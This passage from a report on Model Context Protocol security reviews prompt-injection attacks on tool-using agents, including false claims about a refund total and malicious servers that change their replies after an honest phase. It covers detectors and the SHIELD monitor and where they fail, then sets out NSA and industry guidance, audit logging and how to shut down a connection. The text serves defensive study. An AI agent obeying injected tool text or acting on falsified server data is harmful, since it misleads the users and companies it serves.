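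Without a defence, 17.0% of the attacks succeeded. A defence that restricted tool calls by policy reduced this only to 15.4%. With another defence, which detected and removed injected text, attacks that gave the agent a new objective succeeded only 2.4% of the time. But attacks that made a false claim about the current situation, such as the authorised refund total, still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A gateway could stop the false refund with a rule that compares the amount with the shop's record, but someone would have to write such a rule for each kind of decision.

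Detectors can also block harmless tools. In *Log-To-Leak* (2026), a prompt-injection detector flagged 74 of 90 tool descriptions from GitHub's MCP server as injections. It would have rejected most harmless tools, whose descriptions also contain instructions, and it still missed 9% of the malicious descriptions.

*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker adapt the injected text over several attempts. It tests several defences on three existing agent benchmarks, none of which is specific to MCP. No defence consistently achieved both strong security and a good task completion rate.

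### Servers that turn malicious later

A long connection gives a server time to behave well before it attacks. The package `postmark-mcp` had fifteen clean versions before an update began sending users' message data to an unauthorised address. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested servers that return honest results for the first few calls and then false or incomplete ones.

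They also built a monitor, SHIELD, which uses the early replies as a baseline. It flags later replies with missing fields, unusual values or an unexpected number of records. They tried nine kinds of attack on six models, including these three:

| Attack | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| The server reverses the meaning of a result, such as "pass" to "fail" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
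| The server changes values gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| The server returns genuine data about the wrong company or project | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| All nine kinds | 69.5% | 42.7% |

SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest replies on average. It did little against servers that returned genuine data about the wrong subject, because nothing in the data looks unusual. A server that lies from the first call could also corrupt the baseline. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the honest phase makes models less suspicious, but they did not test this by running the same attacks without an honest phase.

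### Why published success rates are hard to compare

Few studies test more than one MCP defence on the same attacks. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, reviewed six published systems and found that each used its own data and way of counting. One study reported a reduction in attacks of up to 94% in its abstract, but average reductions of 37.2% to 51.3% in its results table.

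CASCADE's developers audited their own system, which can allow a message, block it or refer it to a person. One version blocked 1.51% of harmless messages, and blocked or referred 11.70% of them. It referred 68.5% of all traffic to a person. A company choosing a gateway should therefore ask how much legitimate work it would block and how much it would hold for review.

### Which components existing defences cover

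*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, April 2026) assigns each of 49 attacks from earlier research to the first component of an MCP system that could prevent it, with a second component as a fallback. For a rug pull, the first component is the registry that lists the server. Because a registry can only check the server before anyone uses it, the host has to catch any later change.

They then judged which attacks each of 13 defences could reasonably detect, block or limit. They based this on how each defence works and did not run any attacks. Their summary gives these figures:

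| Component | Highest share of attacks that one defence covers |
|---|---|
| Model | 44% (MCIP-Guardian and MCP-Guard) |
| Host | 38% (MCP-Gateway) |
| Client | 36% (MCP-Guardian, MCP-Defender and AIM-MCP) |
| Server | 50% (MCP-Guardian and ToolHive) |
| Network transport | 50% (MCP-Gateway) |
| Registries and supply chain | 100% (ToolHive) |

The paper concludes that the host, transport and supply chain are poorly protected, but its own figures contradict this for the supply chain. According to its table of percentages, ToolHive covers every supply-chain attack. According to a more detailed table, ToolHive covers none of them, but MCP-Scan, a scanner for tool definitions, covers most. The percentages are therefore unreliable, but neither table supports the claim that the supply chain lacks defences.

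The gaps at the host and in transport are more convincing because they appear in both tables. For example, none of the 13 defences covered control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker changes the sequence of the model's tool calls. According to the paper's text, only MCP-Gateway covers transport at all, but the summary table also gives MCP-Guard and AIM-MCP 25%. The figures also leave out protections that are not separate products, such as TLS, which already stops most attackers who try to intercept traffic. Low transport coverage therefore does not mean that connections are unprotected.

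### Guidance from the NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI

The NSA's guidance of May 2026 groups its advice under nine headings. They include the sandboxing, argument checks, separation of tools and network scans described earlier. The guidance also advises organisations to:

- choose servers that someone still maintains, since many popular ones no longer have active developers
- sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time
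- treat the output of each tool as untrusted input to the next
- record every tool and model call
- keep an inventory of servers with their versions and known flaws, and install patches.

The advice on signatures has the same limit as AttestMCP. The NSA also suggests scanning outputs for forbidden keywords, which an attacker can avoid by rewording. Its guidance predates the 2026-07-28 revision, so its warnings about session hijacking now apply mainly to older deployments.

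The Coalition for Secure AI published a list of threats in January 2026. It sorts them into twelve categories:

| Area | Categories |
|---|---|
| Identity and access | Authentication; access control |
| Input | Input validation; separation of data from instructions |
| Data and code | Confidentiality; integrity |
| Network | Session and transport security; network isolation |
| Operation | Trust and privileges; resource limits; supply chain; logging |

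The document refers to "nearly forty" threats, but its numbered list has 34. Seven are specific to MCP, such as tool poisoning. Eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP, such as users who approve prompts out of habit. The other 19 are conventional, such as stolen credentials and command injection. More than half of the listed threats therefore require ordinary security work that an organisation may already know how to do.

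The coalition also suggests locking the host's settings so that ordinary users can't turn off confirmation prompts. This would prevent them from choosing "Always Allow", but they would see more prompts.

### What an audit log must record

Suppose the accountant's customer list ends up with a stranger. An investigator has to find out whether someone stole a token, a server changed its tools or a document contained hidden instructions. The evidence comes from different stages of the connection:

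| Question | Record | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Which program was running? | The local server's command, package version and hash | Host |
| Whose access did the call use? | The verified user, the client and an identifier for the token | Server or gateway |
| Had a tool changed? | The text and hash of each definition, and the time of approval | Host |
| What had the model read? | Each tool result, in order, with the server that supplied it | Host |
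| What did the model do? | The user's request, the tool and the exact arguments | Host; the server can confirm the call |
| Did a person approve it? | The text on the screen and the person's answer | Host |
| What continued afterwards? | Task IDs, changes of status and attempts to cancel | Server or gateway |

In this case, the log might show that the model read a supplier's invoice at 10:12 and e-mailed the customer list at 10:14. If the definitions had not changed and the call came from the accountant's own host, the invoice would be the likely cause. The investigator could then check the invoice's text.

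The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging at the host, client and server, including the prompt that led to each call, because a gateway's log alone would omit the user's request and anything a local server returned. An organisation can match these records by trace identifier, verified user and time.

The NSA recommends recording hashes of results where feasible. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a saved result is unchanged, but not to recover an instruction hidden in it, so someone also has to keep the text, at least for a limited time. The log may then contain sensitive data, such as a customer list, so it needs strict access controls.

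The log should never contain a working token. Session IDs and state handles are safer stored as keyed hashes, which let an investigator match entries but not use the originals. The organisation should store the log where neither the server nor the model can edit it, because an attacker who controls either could otherwise remove the evidence. It can also set up alerts for the signs the NSA lists, such as repeated authorisation failures and malformed requests.

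### Ending a connection

Closing the host's window may leave tasks, tokens and stored data behind. To disconnect the invoice server completely, the accountant's company could proceed as follows:

1. **Cancel the tasks.** The client sends `tasks/cancel` and keeps checking until each task has ended. The token has to stay active for this.
2. **Close the streams.** Under the 2025-11-25 revision, the client also sends a DELETE request with the session ID.
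3. **Delete the stored state.** The server removes the user's state handles, waiting messages and old task results. Under the newer revision, it needs a deletion tool or a time limit for this.
4. **Stop the local processes.** A local server may have started other programs, which can keep running after it exits. Running it in a container lets the host stop them all together.
5. **Revoke the tokens.** This has to include the refresh token, or its holder can obtain a new access token.
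6. **Withdraw the server's own access.** If the invoice server holds a separate token for the accounting service, it could otherwise keep reading invoices after the accountant disconnects.
7. **Remove the configuration entry and saved approvals.** Otherwise the host may start the server again the next day.

If someone has stolen the token, the company should instead revoke it first, then have the server's operator stop the tasks.

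Revocation may not take effect immediately. Some servers verify a token's signature without checking with the authorisation server that the token is still valid, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. The NSA notes that MCP does not specify how token renewal or revocation must be handled. Short-lived tokens reduce the delay. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends DPoP, a standard in which the client signs a proof for each request with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

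When a company retires a server for everyone, it has to find every copy and every host that connects to it. The coalition recommends a central inventory that lists each server's version, owner and purpose. The company can then test the shutdown by trying an old token, session ID, state handle and task ID. The server should reject all of them.
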